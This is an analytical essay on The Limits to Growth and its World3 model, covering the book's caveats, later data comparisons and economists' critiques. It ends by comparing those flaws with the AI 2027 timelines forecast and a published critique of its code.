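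The Limits to Growth still made a prediction, because saying that a growing system will overshoot and collapse is a claim about the future even with no year attached. A scenario also becomes more like a prediction when its author expects its conditions to be met. Meadows and colleagues called continued growth the apparent goal of the present world system, and said that most policymakers were pursuing aims at odds with their conclusions. They evidently thought that people would go on as before without a great change of mind. It was reasonable for readers to take the standard run as what Meadows and colleagues feared would happen.

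The jacket of the first edition, which Human Progress quotes, went much further. It described the world that readers' grandchildren would inherit, with industrial production at zero and civilisation "a distant memory", followed by the line "This is the world that the computer forecasts." The jacket dropped the condition, left out the runs in which the world stabilises, and called the result a forecast, which the authors had taken care not to do. Publishers usually write jackets, so the authors may not have chosen these words, but buyers would have seen them first.

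The jacket could have included both the uncertainty and the date. The Club of Rome's website does so in a sentence only slightly longer than the jacket's, summarizing Meadows and colleagues as saying that the earth "probably cannot support" present rates of growth much beyond 2100, "if that long".

*The Limits to Growth* itself added to the sense of urgency by opening its introduction with a 1969 statement by U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, that UN members had "perhaps ten years left" to start working together on the arms race, population and the environment. The authors then asked whether he was right about the deadline. U Thant meant a deadline for action, after which he feared the problems would be beyond control, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the date of the disaster.

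The authors and their publisher share the blame for the story about minerals, and the jacket encouraged people to treat a computer run as a prophecy. But they did little to invite the claim that society would collapse by 2000. The jacket gave no date, and the first numbered conclusion allowed for up to a hundred years. The critics who shortened that to thirty introduced the error.

The jacket of The Limits to Growth left out the caveats before any journalist had reviewed the book, whereas Ben Landau-Taylor says that activists and journalists drop them. The book's caveat about reserves comes on page 63, after the table, and its caveat about prediction comes on page 92. Someone who read only the jacket and the table would have missed both.

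## Do later data support the report?

Some defenders of *The Limits to Growth* say that it was partly right as well as misquoted. In 2016 Jackson and Webster reported "unsettling evidence" that society was still following the standard run, the scenario in which industry collapses this century as resources run down. Such claims rest on a few studies that compare World3's curves with what happened after 1972. The standard run matched the last decades of the twentieth century fairly well, but this is weak evidence for the collapse, because the parts of World3 that cause it had hardly affected its curves by then.

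### Thirty years of data

In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner, a physicist at Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios from the book. He believed this was the first detailed comparison. The scenarios were the standard run, a run that combined all the new technologies without limiting growth, and a stabilised run. He started in 1970 because the MIT team had adjusted the model to fit earlier data, so a match before then would prove little.

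For each of eight quantities, Turner checked how far the model was from the data in 2000 and whether the two were changing at a similar speed. Given how rough world statistics are, he accepted gaps of up to 20 per cent in the level and 50 per cent in the speed. He also calculated an average error for the whole period:

*normalised error = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of the data*

If a model always missed by 10 units and the data averaged 100, the error would be 10 per cent. In the standard run, only the death rate had an error above 20 per cent.

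| Quantity | What Turner measured | The standard run in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | Very close |
| Food per person | Calories supplied | Within about 5% |
| Industrial output per person | UN production index | Within 15% |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | Close to electricity use, well above literacy |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | Within about 15% |
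| Resources left | Fossil fuels | Slightly below the estimated 76–91% |

The other two scenarios did worse. Both overestimated food and services, and projected less than half the real pollution. But they assumed policies and technologies that the world had not adopted, so we can learn little about World3 from their failure. Turner acknowledged that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model.

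The standard run deserves some credit for predicting population better than a simple extension of the 1970 trend. If the population of 3.6 billion had kept growing by 2.1 per cent a year, it would have reached about 6.7 billion by 2000. The standard run gave 6 billion, and the real number was about 6.1 billion. This was partly luck, because real birth and death rates were both lower than in the model and the two errors cancelled out.

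### Why a good fit proved so little

Turner thought the match gave World3 "a degree of validation". He argued that the model's parts affect one another so much that a serious flaw in one should cause visible errors in the others. But the errors in births and deaths cancelled out, which shows that this doesn't always happen. A flaw in a part of the model that isn't active yet also can't cause errors in the other parts.

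The standard run collapses because mining takes a growing share of industrial capital. Meadows and colleagues held that share at 5 per cent until nearly half the original resources were gone. It then climbs steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the resources are left. In 2000 the standard run still had well over half its resources, so it would have looked the same up to that year, and matched Turner's data equally well, if the team had assumed that mining would never get harder.

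Pollution is similar. In World3, pollution must reach 40 times its 1970 level to shorten lives by 10 per cent. By Turner's measure, the real level in 2000 was 2.7 times the 1970 level, which in the model shortens lives by about 0.2 per cent. The data were therefore hardly a test of the team's guess about the effect of much heavier pollution.

Models with and without a later collapse would both have fitted the data up to 2000, so the fit should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance of collapse. The steady metal prices that critics point to are also weak evidence, because mining costs in World3 are still low at this stage too.

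Turner recognised most of this. He wrote that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good enough advance knowledge of the thresholds at which resource depletion and pollution start to do serious harm.

### A collapse due in 2015

Turner went further six years later in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014). His new data, which SERC's *Standard run graphs from Turner (2014)* (2015) reproduces, ran to 2010 and again stayed close to the standard run. In that scenario, according to Turner, collapse first appears in about 2015, when industrial output per person begins to fall sharply. Death rates rise from 2020, and population falls after about 2030. He asked whether the financial crisis might already be related to the same process.

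The Australian economist John Quiggin described this as "a pretty big call", since 2015 was less than four months away. He republished his post a year later as *Is global collapse imminent?* (Quiggin, 2015) to reopen the discussion.

The sharp fall didn't come. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, found that industrial production was growing more slowly but saw no turning point yet. In 2020 the world's death rate rose for the first time since 1964, which they mentioned alongside a fall in the UN's Human Development Index, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. But the obvious cause was Covid-19, whereas deaths rise in the standard run because food and health care become scarce. Nebel and colleagues said World3 can't reproduce short-term events such as the pandemic. By 2023 the death rate had fallen most of the way back, and the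 index was above its 2019 level.

This failure would serve sceptics better than the dates from the table of reserves, because World3 itself produced the date. The failure counts more against Turner than against the MIT team, who had said that the exact timing of their curves meant nothing. But anyone who cites the standard run's good fit up to 2010 should also mention what happened after that.

### Two futures that look the same

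Gaya Herrington, who worked for the accounting firm KPMG, published *Update to limits to growth* in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* in 2021. The paper began as her master's thesis at Harvard. She compared ten quantities with four scenarios, using Turner's measures and data that mostly began in 1990 and ended between 2015 and 2020. She also added a run that Turner had left out, in which resources are doubled and pollution causes the collapse.

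She used the 2004 version of World3, which the MIT authors had by then adjusted to later data, so her results test a revised model more than the 1972 forecasts. She counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, and gave a point to every scenario in a tie. The technology scenario scored seven, doubled resources six, the standard run four and the stabilised world three.

| Gap between model and latest data | Doubled resources | Technology |
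|---|---|---|
| Population | −5% | −5% |
| Birth rate | −10% | −10% |
| Death rate | +8% | +6% |
| Food per person | −14% | −12% |
| Industrial output per person (two measures) | −7%, +13% | −6%, +13% |
| Human welfare | −2% | −1% |
| Ecological footprint | +19% | +18% |
| What happens later | Pollution causes a collapse | The cost of technology causes a moderate decline |

These two scenarios never differ by more than two percentage points in this table, but only one ends in collapse. The technology scenario's one-point lead could come from human welfare alone. That scenario qualified on welfare because its rate of change was off by 40 per cent, within the 50 per cent limit, while the doubled-resources scenario's rate was off by 62 per cent. Herrington warned that another year's data could reverse this.

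Her limits for error were also generous. The stabilised scenario assumes that from 2002 people everywhere wanted small families and deliberately restrained industry. That didn't happen, yet the scenario's average error was no more than 20 per cent on everything except pollution. A scenario can pass her test even when its main assumption is false, so passing is weak evidence that the scenario is right.

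Rates of change reveal more than levels. By Herrington's formula, food per person was falling in all four scenarios over the last five years of data, while the real figure was rising. Herrington explained that small movements in the data inflate such percentages. She is right, but this effect can't turn a rise into a fall. In the standard run, industrial output per person had almost stopped growing, while real output still grew. This is what we would expect if the model had reached its peak and the world had not.

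Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within about a decade, but that it was unclear from World3 whether a collapse would follow. *Vice* overstated this conclusion in a headline that said society was "on Schedule" to collapse.

### Fitting World3 to the present

Nebel and colleagues, at a technical university in Cologne, used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's settings, such as the lifetime of machines and the original stock of resources, to match eight sets of data covering up to fifty years. The computer tried a range of values for one setting at a time, kept the best, and repeated the process until the fit stopped improving much. The total error fell by 18 per cent, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. In the new run, resource depletion still causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

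A search that can adjust 35 numbers will nearly always improve the fit, so a smaller error doesn't show that the forecast is better. A fairer test would have been to fit the model to the years before, say, 2000 and then check it against the years since. The fit also improved only for some variables. It was much better for industrial output, pollution and services, but slightly worse for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled.

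Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110, which delayed the pollution peak by about half a century. The average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15. Two years is far too short for factories and heavy machinery, so either that starting value is a misprint or much of the improvement came from correcting it.

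The search's result also depended on where it began. When it began with the original stock of resources, it ended with slightly less. Beginning with twice the original stock led to a figure between the original and the double, with a slightly smaller error. So fifty years of data were not enough to determine the size of the stock, which in World3 helps determine whether resources or pollution ends growth.

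Nebel and colleagues warned that the links in the World3 model are valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse while the model would keep the old links. The warning is sensible, but it means that their run gives little evidence about how deep or how fast a collapse would be.

### The two things nobody can measure well

The studies disagree about which limit the world is approaching. Turner's data fitted the standard run best, but Herrington found a better match with doubled resources. Nebel and colleagues then found that the standard run fitted slightly better, with an error of 0.332 against 0.347 for doubled resources. The choice between the two runs depends on non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) acknowledged in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that World3's assumptions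 about both are hard to check with the available data.

World3 combines all metals and fuels in one stock, so researchers have to choose something to represent it. Turner counted only fossil fuels and treated metals as practically unlimited, an assumption that favoured the critics. His estimates of the original stock still ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules of energy, mainly because nobody knows how much coal people will be willing to burn. He added that replacing fossil fuels with solar power would be much the same in World3 as having unlimited resources, in which case growth would have to end for another reason.

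Herrington updated Turner's fossil-fuel series and added a similar one. But she gave the standard run and the doubled-resources scenario the same curve for the fraction of resources left, so she couldn't tell them apart by the one assumption on which they differ. The identical curves are puzzling, because 30 per cent of a stock is only 15 per cent of a stock twice as large. Nebel and colleagues used yearly fuel consumption to avoid estimating the stock, but this measures how fast people are using resources, not how much is left.

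Herrington used carbon dioxide in the air and discarded plastic as measures of pollution. The model was about 20 per cent too low on one and more than 60 per cent too high on the other. In World3, pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests in ways the team largely guessed. Carbon dioxide does its damage mainly by changing the climate, so even a perfect match in quantity wouldn't show that the model predicts the harm correctly.

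By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run had assumed. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, later proposed that pollution, above all from greenhouse gases, would stop growth instead. He was right to change his mind when the evidence changed, and the book had already included such a scenario. But nearly all its scenarios end in collapse, for different reasons, so a defender can usually find one that resembles the latest trend. A defender would be more convincing if they chose one scenario in advance and said what would count against it.

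Researchers can also study the causes of collapse directly. Turner's 2014 paper and the Cologne group both pointed to the falling amount of energy that producers get back for each unit they use to extract oil. This is better evidence than another matching curve because it tests the mechanism. But it concerns one fuel, and cheaper energy from other sources could make up for the decline.

Berndt Warm has used world vehicle production to represent industrial output. The blogger netzero2050 writes in *Limits to Growth Update* that Warm's results suggest growth in key physical goods is slowing, as it does in World3. Car production can level off because people already own enough cars or keep them longer, so it is a poor guide to industry as a whole.

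Brian Hayes, a science writer who examined the model for *American Scientist* in 2012, called it "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". It is hard to disagree, because so much depends on quantities that nobody can measure. The model can still support a true conclusion, since growing fast towards a limit and reacting late is dangerous whatever numbers World3 uses. But those numbers can't show how close the limit is.

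### Which claims have held up

The standard run is wrong if read as a timetable. The team's 1974 technical report gave numbers that the book's graphs had left out. Food and industrial output per person were to peak in 2015, and population was to peak at 7 billion in 2030. World population passed 8 billion in 2022, and both food and industrial output per person continued to grow after 2015. Pollution was to reach 11 times its 1970 level by 2035, which on Turner's measure would require about 580 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level in 2025 was about 427 parts per million, rising by roughly 3 a year.

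People are also better fed and healthier than in 1972, and have done better than the MIT team feared. The food supply has risen from around 2,400 calories a day per person in 1970 to nearly 3,000, although some of that goes to waste. World life expectancy is about 73 years, compared with nearly 70 in the team's first stabilised run, which they offered as a desirable future.

The book was right that industry and population would keep growing for decades after 1972 and that pollution would build up in the atmosphere. Later events also give some support to its argument that overcoming one limit can expose another. Plentiful fossil fuels postponed the resource shortage projected in the standard run, but burning them is warming the climate. This does not confirm the book's forecast that such connected problems would end in collapse.

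That forecast is still undecided, because the first conclusion covered a hundred years, of which more than forty remain. A count of past warnings should therefore list the book's main warning as unresolved and its claims about land and how long known reserves would last as failures.

Robert Solow, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who had been one of the book's harshest critics, came to a similar view. He said in 2009 that the situation "may have changed" after thirty years, and that it would probably become more important to study how growth, natural resources and the environment affect one another. He was agreeing that the book's question was worth studying, which did not commit him to World3's projections.

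## What did economists find wrong with World3?

Robert Solow's "Is the End of the World at Hand?" (1973) was one of the sharpest attacks on *The Limits to Growth*, though he softened towards the book much later. Solow argued that the collapse was closer to an assumption of the model than a conclusion from it. Most economists who studied the model agreed. They thought the MIT team had let people's demands keep growing while leaving out, or tightly restricting, most of what people do to meet them.

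Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross had already made the same criticism more rudely in their 1972 *New York Times* review, which misdescribed some of the runs. They called the book a rediscovery of the oldest maxim of computer science, "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

At first, few critics could examine World3. In *Limits to Growth Revisited*, a survey of the debate, Hecox (1976) complained that the team took more than two and a half years to publish its technical report, although it showed drafts to a few critics. Several others therefore attacked World2, Jay Forrester's smaller model, whose equations were published in 1971. Hecox considered the models essentially the same, but a fault in one of World2's equations would not necessarily be in World3.

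### No prices and few substitutes

World3 has no prices, so it can't represent the process by which Julian Simon thought shortages correct themselves. Scarcity in the model only makes mining require more capital, which leaves less for factories. It doesn't lead anyone to design machines that need less metal. Solow thought this left out the main way market economies respond to scarcity.

The charge that World3 allows no substitution is only partly right. Because the team put all metals and fuels into one stock, any of them can replace any other at no cost, which is easier than in reality. But capital, labour and knowledge can't replace the stock as a whole. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus called such an input "essential", meaning that each unit of output needs a minimum amount of it, however much people have of everything else. If an essential input keeps shrinking and technology never lowers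 the minimum, output has to shrink too.

Nordhaus admitted that "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." A high copper price helps only if there is more copper, or a substitute, to find. World3's lack of prices therefore matters less than its lack of the substitutes and inventions that prices would have encouraged.

The MIT team included prices in a separate model of chromium, and the supply still ran out. That is a partial defence, since it shows that adding prices needn't remove a limit. But the team left prices out of World3, the model that produced the collapse.

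Nordhaus also found that nearly all American resource prices, even the price of farmland, had fallen relative to wages since 1870. Standing timber was the exception. Most of the decline had stopped by about 1970, but his figures showed no general turn towards scarcity.

### Technology that improves in steps

Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, made the most damaging criticism in testimony to Congress in 1973. They accused the MIT team of loading its case by letting population, factories and pollution grow exponentially in the model, while the technologies for finding resources and controlling pollution improved only in separate steps, if at all.

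Carl Kaysen, an economist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued in "The Computer That Printed Out WOLF" that if technology also grows exponentially, the limits move and a crisis is no longer inevitable.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose people start with 250 units of a resource, matching the 250-year supply the MIT team assumed. They use one unit in the first year, and their use grows by 3 per cent a year. The total, including what they have already used, may also grow as they find new deposits or learn to work poorer ones.

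| Yearly growth in available resources | When the resource runs out | Yearly use by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | After 71 years | 8.5 times the first year's |
| 2% | After 202 years | 425 times the first year's |
| 4% | Never | No limit |

In the last case people never use more than about 6 per cent of what is available. The resource lasts for ever only if the rate is at least 3 per cent. Doubling the original 250 units once would add only 21 years, which is why the team's runs with twice the resources or a quarter of the pollution didn't impress economists. Nordhaus compared the team to a conjuror who puts only dead rabbits into a hat and then pulls them out.

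The MIT team could reply that no physical stock can grow by 4 per cent a year for ever. The world's known copper reserves are roughly a billion tonnes, and after a thousand years of such growth they would weigh tens of thousands of times as much as the Earth. Endless growth in resources must therefore mean growth in what people can do with them, such as sending more messages through less metal. That may continue for a very long time, but nobody has shown that it will always keep pace with demand.

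An economist who denied that the world would collapse by 2100, though, didn't have to prove that growth could go on for ever. With growth of 2.9 per cent, just below the threshold, the resource in the example would last about 2,000 years.

### What happened when critics changed the model

In August 1972 the ecologist Robert Boyd published an experiment with World2 in *Science*. He added a technology variable that grew over time, so that people could produce more food, use fewer resources and pollute less. The simulated world then prospered instead of collapsing. This outcome followed from the technological optimist's assumptions Boyd had put in, and he wasn't predicting it. Forrester's pessimistic outcome likewise followed from his more pessimistic assumptions, and running the model couldn't show which assumptions were right.

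Three other researchers reported similar results in *Nature* that month after letting the simulated society react to worsening conditions. Allen (1975) examined two modifications of the world model in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. She concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable the model was for making policy.

The most thorough study came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Its researchers had seen drafts of the technical report, so they could test World3 as well as World2. In *Models of Doom* (1973), they let available resources and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year instead of once. Enough improvement postponed the collapse indefinitely. They concluded that the results depended on a few key assumptions, and that the MIT team's assumptions were too pessimistic.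 One of the researchers, Christopher Freeman, still called the model one of the most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science.

The MIT team replied in "A Response to Sussex", which covered five main areas of disagreement. They said the critics had applied "micro reasoning to macro problems" and had misunderstood or misrepresented the team's arguments. They also complained that the Sussex group offered no rival model of how growth and resources affect each other, and never said precisely which inventions and social changes would allow growth to continue. Forrester had similarly argued in *World Dynamics* that everyone relies on some model of the world, if only a mental one, and that people who think they have a better one should write it down.

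This is a fair demand to make of someone who recommends a policy, because governments have to act on some view of the future. But it is a weak defence of World3. If an engineer calculates that a bridge will fall, and a colleague gets a different answer by slightly changing a number the engineer guessed, the colleague has found a problem with the calculation without designing another bridge.

The team had a better argument about delay. Marie Jahoda, a psychologist in the Sussex group, thought the model ignored people's ability to change their institutions when conditions become intolerable. Hecox replied that the critics hadn't explained why they ignored the time societies take to recognise a problem. If harm appears decades after its cause, people may begin to adapt too late. A run in which technology improves every year also assumes that somebody is already working on the right problems,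 which the critics hadn't shown.

Nordhaus later extended the argument about sensitivity with a tiny model containing only people, work and food. By changing two numbers, he could make it grow smoothly, cycle regularly or fluctuate without any pattern. In the last case, a minute change at the start led to a different future. World3 has about 150 equations, many with delays and sharp bends, and Nordhaus doubted that anyone, critics included, had fully understood how it behaved.

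### Relations that nobody had estimated

Nordhaus had first attacked this kind of model twenty years earlier, in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He objected that World2 had 43 variables but that "not a single relationship or variable" came from data or empirical studies. Economists usually use statistics to estimate how strong a relationship is, such as the one between income and births. For World2, Forrester had mostly drawn curves that seemed plausible to him.

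Nordhaus took the model's assumption about how population growth responds to income, holding food, crowding and pollution constant, and plotted it against figures from real countries. The two didn't match. Forrester replied in 1974 that the comparison was unfair because food and crowding also change as a real country gets richer, so the whole model has to be run before it is compared with data. He ran it and got a curve of roughly the right shape.

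Forrester was right about the comparison, but a roughly correct shape is a low standard, because models that predict very different futures could meet it. Ugo Bardi defends him in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) by pointing out that Isaac Newton didn't get his law of gravity by fitting a curve to data either. Newton proposed a law and then checked that it predicted the orbits astronomers had observed. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't help World2 much. Astronomers could check Newton's law repeatedly against many planets, while there is only one world economy and the predicted collapse hasn't had time to happen.

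Another exchange concerned an equation that Nordhaus said implied that doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple iron output. Bardi answers in Resilience that Nordhaus considered the equation in isolation, and that its interaction with the model's other equations would correct the result. Those equations may keep both inputs from ever doubling in the model, but they don't make this one an accurate description of iron production.

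Bardi also suspects that the *Economic Journal*, which had published Nordhaus's attack, refused to print Forrester's reply, but he has no record that Forrester sent it there. The reply appeared in *Policy Sciences*, where few economists would have seen it.

Critics of the population equations objected that the MIT team tied birth rates mainly to economic conditions, so in the model poor countries had to industrialise before families became smaller. Mahbub ul Haq of the World Bank, whom Hecox quotes, pointed out that births were already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate figures. Optimists thought vigorous programmes could reduce them further even where people were poor. Hecox answered that the population would still grow a great deal before falling births could stop it.

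Nordhaus found another problem with the modellers' invented measures in the sequel. *Beyond the Limits* (1992) described a stable world producing $350 of industrial output per person a year, with material comforts like those of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus noted that income per person in the rich countries was about $20,170. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 should have referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that it was still eleven times too low, and the model didn't include consumer goods as a separate quantity.

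### One resource and one pollutant

The scientist Vaclav Smil, who knew World3's programming language and went through the model line by line, was astonished that it treated all resources as one quantity and all pollutants as another. He saw no sense in counting oil, which is limited but which other fuels can replace, together with phosphate, which has no substitute in fertiliser but exists in immense deposits. He also objected to combining gases that soon leave the air with radioactive waste that lasts for centuries.

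In *Models of Doom*, Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair argued that counting pollution only as a world total also did practical harm. People who see a filthy river or a smoky city demand a cleanup, so pollution often provokes a response long before it threatens the planet. A model with only a world total leaves out that response. They said it drew attention away from urgent problems that people could still solve and towards "an imaginary race against time between Life and Global asphyxiation".

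The economists were right about rivers and smoke, which many rich countries did clean up. Their argument fails for carbon dioxide, which mixes throughout the atmosphere, so each country gets only a small part of the benefit of reducing its own emissions. In 1973, Kneese and Ridker said that carbon dioxide might impose a fairly firm limit in the long run, in the same testimony in which they accused The Limits to Growth of loading its case. They also worried that people might release "a disastrously virulent substance" on themselves.

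### A rival model from Latin America

One group of critics did build a model of its own. In 1970 some Latin American researchers discussed the world model with members of the Club of Rome in Rio de Janeiro and thought it reflected the worries of rich countries. A team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, published its alternative in English in 1976 as *Catastrophe or New Society?*

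Herrera and his colleagues argued that two-thirds of humanity already lived in the catastrophe the MIT team had forecast. They thought the important limits were social and political. They used their model to find the allocation of labour and capital that would most increase life expectancy. In the model, population growth depended on living conditions, and people had fewer children when they had enough food, housing, education and health care. They concluded that the world could meet everyone's basic needs if it produced for that purpose rather than for profit.

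This partly answers the complaint that critics offered no alternative, though the two models had different purposes. World3 was meant to show where existing habits would lead, while the Bariloche model was meant to show what an egalitarian society could achieve. A government could accept both and conclude that habits had to change. The Bariloche model was also a challenge to the MIT team's remedy, because halting growth would be much harder on a village without clean water than on Boston.

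### How much do limits slow growth?

By 1992 Nordhaus thought that economists should stop arguing about whether limits exist and measure how much they matter. He began with a simple model in which output depends on labour, capital, land, natural resources and technology. If technology stands still, a growing population has less land per person and uses up its resources, so people get poorer. Income per person rises only if

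*h > (1 − labour's share − capital's share) × n + resources' share × μ*

Here *h* is the yearly improvement in technology, *n* is population growth, *μ* is the fraction of the remaining resources that people use each year, and each input's share is the part of total income that goes to it. Nordhaus set the shares at 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital and 0.1 for resources. If population grows by 1 per cent a year and people use 0.5 per cent of the remaining resources each year, technology has to improve by 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25 per cent a year. It had historically improved by 1 to 2 per cent a year in developed countries.

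Nordhaus's equations imply that income per person would halve in about 220 years without technological progress, but double in about 75 years with progress of 1 per cent a year. He showed in a few lines that changing one assumption could reverse the book's conclusion. But he also assumed that people could always make up for a dwindling resource with enough of something else, which the MIT team had ruled out.

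He then used studies of particular industries to estimate how much poorer the world would be in 2050 than if resources stayed as cheap and plentiful as in 1980.

| Source | Loss of world output in 2050 | Loss of yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Global warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
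| Together | 19.4% | 0.309 |

The total reduces growth in income per person from 1.6 to about 1.3 per cent a year, so people in 2050 would be about two and a half times as rich as in 1980, rather than three times. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative and said they left out tropical deforestation, plagues and the loss of genetic diversity.

Martin Weitzman, who commented on the paper, thought that spending on clean-up could understate the true cost of pollution by a factor of two or three. Even if the figure for local pollution were tripled, most of the growth would remain. A more serious problem is that we can learn little about sudden losses from an estimate of steady ones. In the same paper, Nordhaus imagined that a doubling of carbon dioxide would be catastrophic and that nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output. Nature would then remove enough carbon to allow emissions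 of about 7.5 billion tons a year. The world was already emitting 6 billion, so output could grow by only a quarter. He didn't think anyone had shown these assumptions to be realistic, but if they were, adding up small yearly losses would not reveal this limit on output.

### What has lasted

The criticism of how World3 treated technology has held up best, and the MIT team's later book, *Beyond the Limits*, began to address it by letting industry in the model invest in controlling pollution. The criticism that the model had only one resource and one pollutant has also held up, because researchers who update the model still can't agree on what to measure.

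Nordhaus's phrase "measurement without data" was an exaggeration. By 1992 he accepted that the team had tried to match some equations to data, and he praised the careful documentation in its technical report. But many numbers were guesses. Donella Meadows said in 1982 that some were perhaps only "of the right order of magnitude", although she remained confident that the world was unstable. She doubted the assumptions that extra capital is always as productive as the capital before it and that labour adds little to output. Brian Hayes worked through the equations for his American Scientist article *Computation and the Human Predicament*, but this didn't make him more confident in the model's predictions.

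The argument about prices holds for copper and oil, which have owners and markets. Nordhaus conceded that economists couldn't promise it would hold for the environment, and he refused to treat the book's faults as a reason to relax. He wrote that boys who had wrongly cried wolf did not prove "that the woods are safe". Weitzman was less sure of the future than Nordhaus, partly because economists had changed their minds about growth before. Many in the nineteenth century had expected it to stop, later economists had not, and he saw no reason why the prevailing view couldn't change again.

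## Do models of AI risk have the same faults?

Some of them do. Critics say the forecast behind *AI 2027* has much the same faults that economists found in World3: guessed numbers, growth with too little to slow it, and firm conclusions drawn from a few doubtful assumptions. The forecasters accept part of the criticism. But their forecast is about when AI will be able to do certain work, not whether it will kill anyone. People who estimate the danger itself use other methods, and the best-known argument for AI risk doesn't use a model at all.

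### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and soon have a superintelligence. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. Technical appendices support the story. The one on timelines, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimates when companies will have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that could replace their programmers and work thirty times as fast.

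The simpler version of the timelines model starts from measurements by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. In early 2025 the best horizon was about 15 minutes, and the forecasters assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. They also had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years.

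They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Each gave a probability of about 40 per cent to steady doubling, and about the same to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On that second curve, *n* doublings take

*t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months*

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and *t* approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in less than four years and becomes infinite. Changing the 10 per cent changes this result a great deal. These figures assume 2,000 working hours a year and leave out any extra help that AI gives to AI research.

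| How much shorter each doubling is | Months until Jurkovic's threshold | Months until Lifland's threshold | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The forecasters gave no particular reason for 10 per cent, and at first they used exactly that figure in every simulation. But the caption on a graph they shared with the public gave the figure as 15 per cent.

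### What titotal found in the code

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model line by line in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and pointed out that the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. If the longest tasks AI could manage in 2025 took 15 nanoseconds rather than 15 minutes, it would pass Lifland's ten-year threshold only about eight months later. A Reddit user tried this in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

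As titotal accepted, a curve can be useful for a few years even if it gives nonsense later, but the forecasters still needed evidence that theirs was right for those few years. METR had only eleven data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With a little more freedom to ignore points that didn't fit, titotal drew six curves, whose predictions for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. Another blogger admits in *The practical value of flawed models* to setting the chance of the faster-than-exponential curve to about zero when trying out the code.

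Extrapolation of this kind is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal extraction and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. In 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The model had other faults. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more elaborate version, for which they fitted a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks. The code never used that curve and instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates. The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's estimate of the effect was 3 to 30 per cent.

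Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thanked titotal and paid a $500 reward. They agreed that their public graph didn't represent the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for the fast curve. They kept the curve because they thought long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. They suggested that an AI needs fewer new skills to go from hundred-year projects to thousand-year ones than from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. This is plausible, but it's an intuition about machines that nobody has built, and it doesn't justify choosing 10 per cent rather than 5.

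They also called their model the least bad one available and challenged critics to do better. The MIT team had given the Sussex group a similar answer, and it is no stronger as a defence here. titotal advised making plans that would work under many timelines.

### The missing brake

At the end of 2025 the team published a new model. With Lifland's settings, it put the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old model had, and the team said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. About two of the five years came from correcting how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The team hadn't noticed that the old model assumed software progress doesn't get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In that model, if AI doubled the pace of research, progress would stay twice as fast for ever. Another year came from including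 the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had left out.

Both World3 and the old *AI 2027* model let something grow quickly and left out much of what might slow it. But the old *AI 2027* model was too optimistic about technology, while the economists thought World3 was too pessimistic about it.

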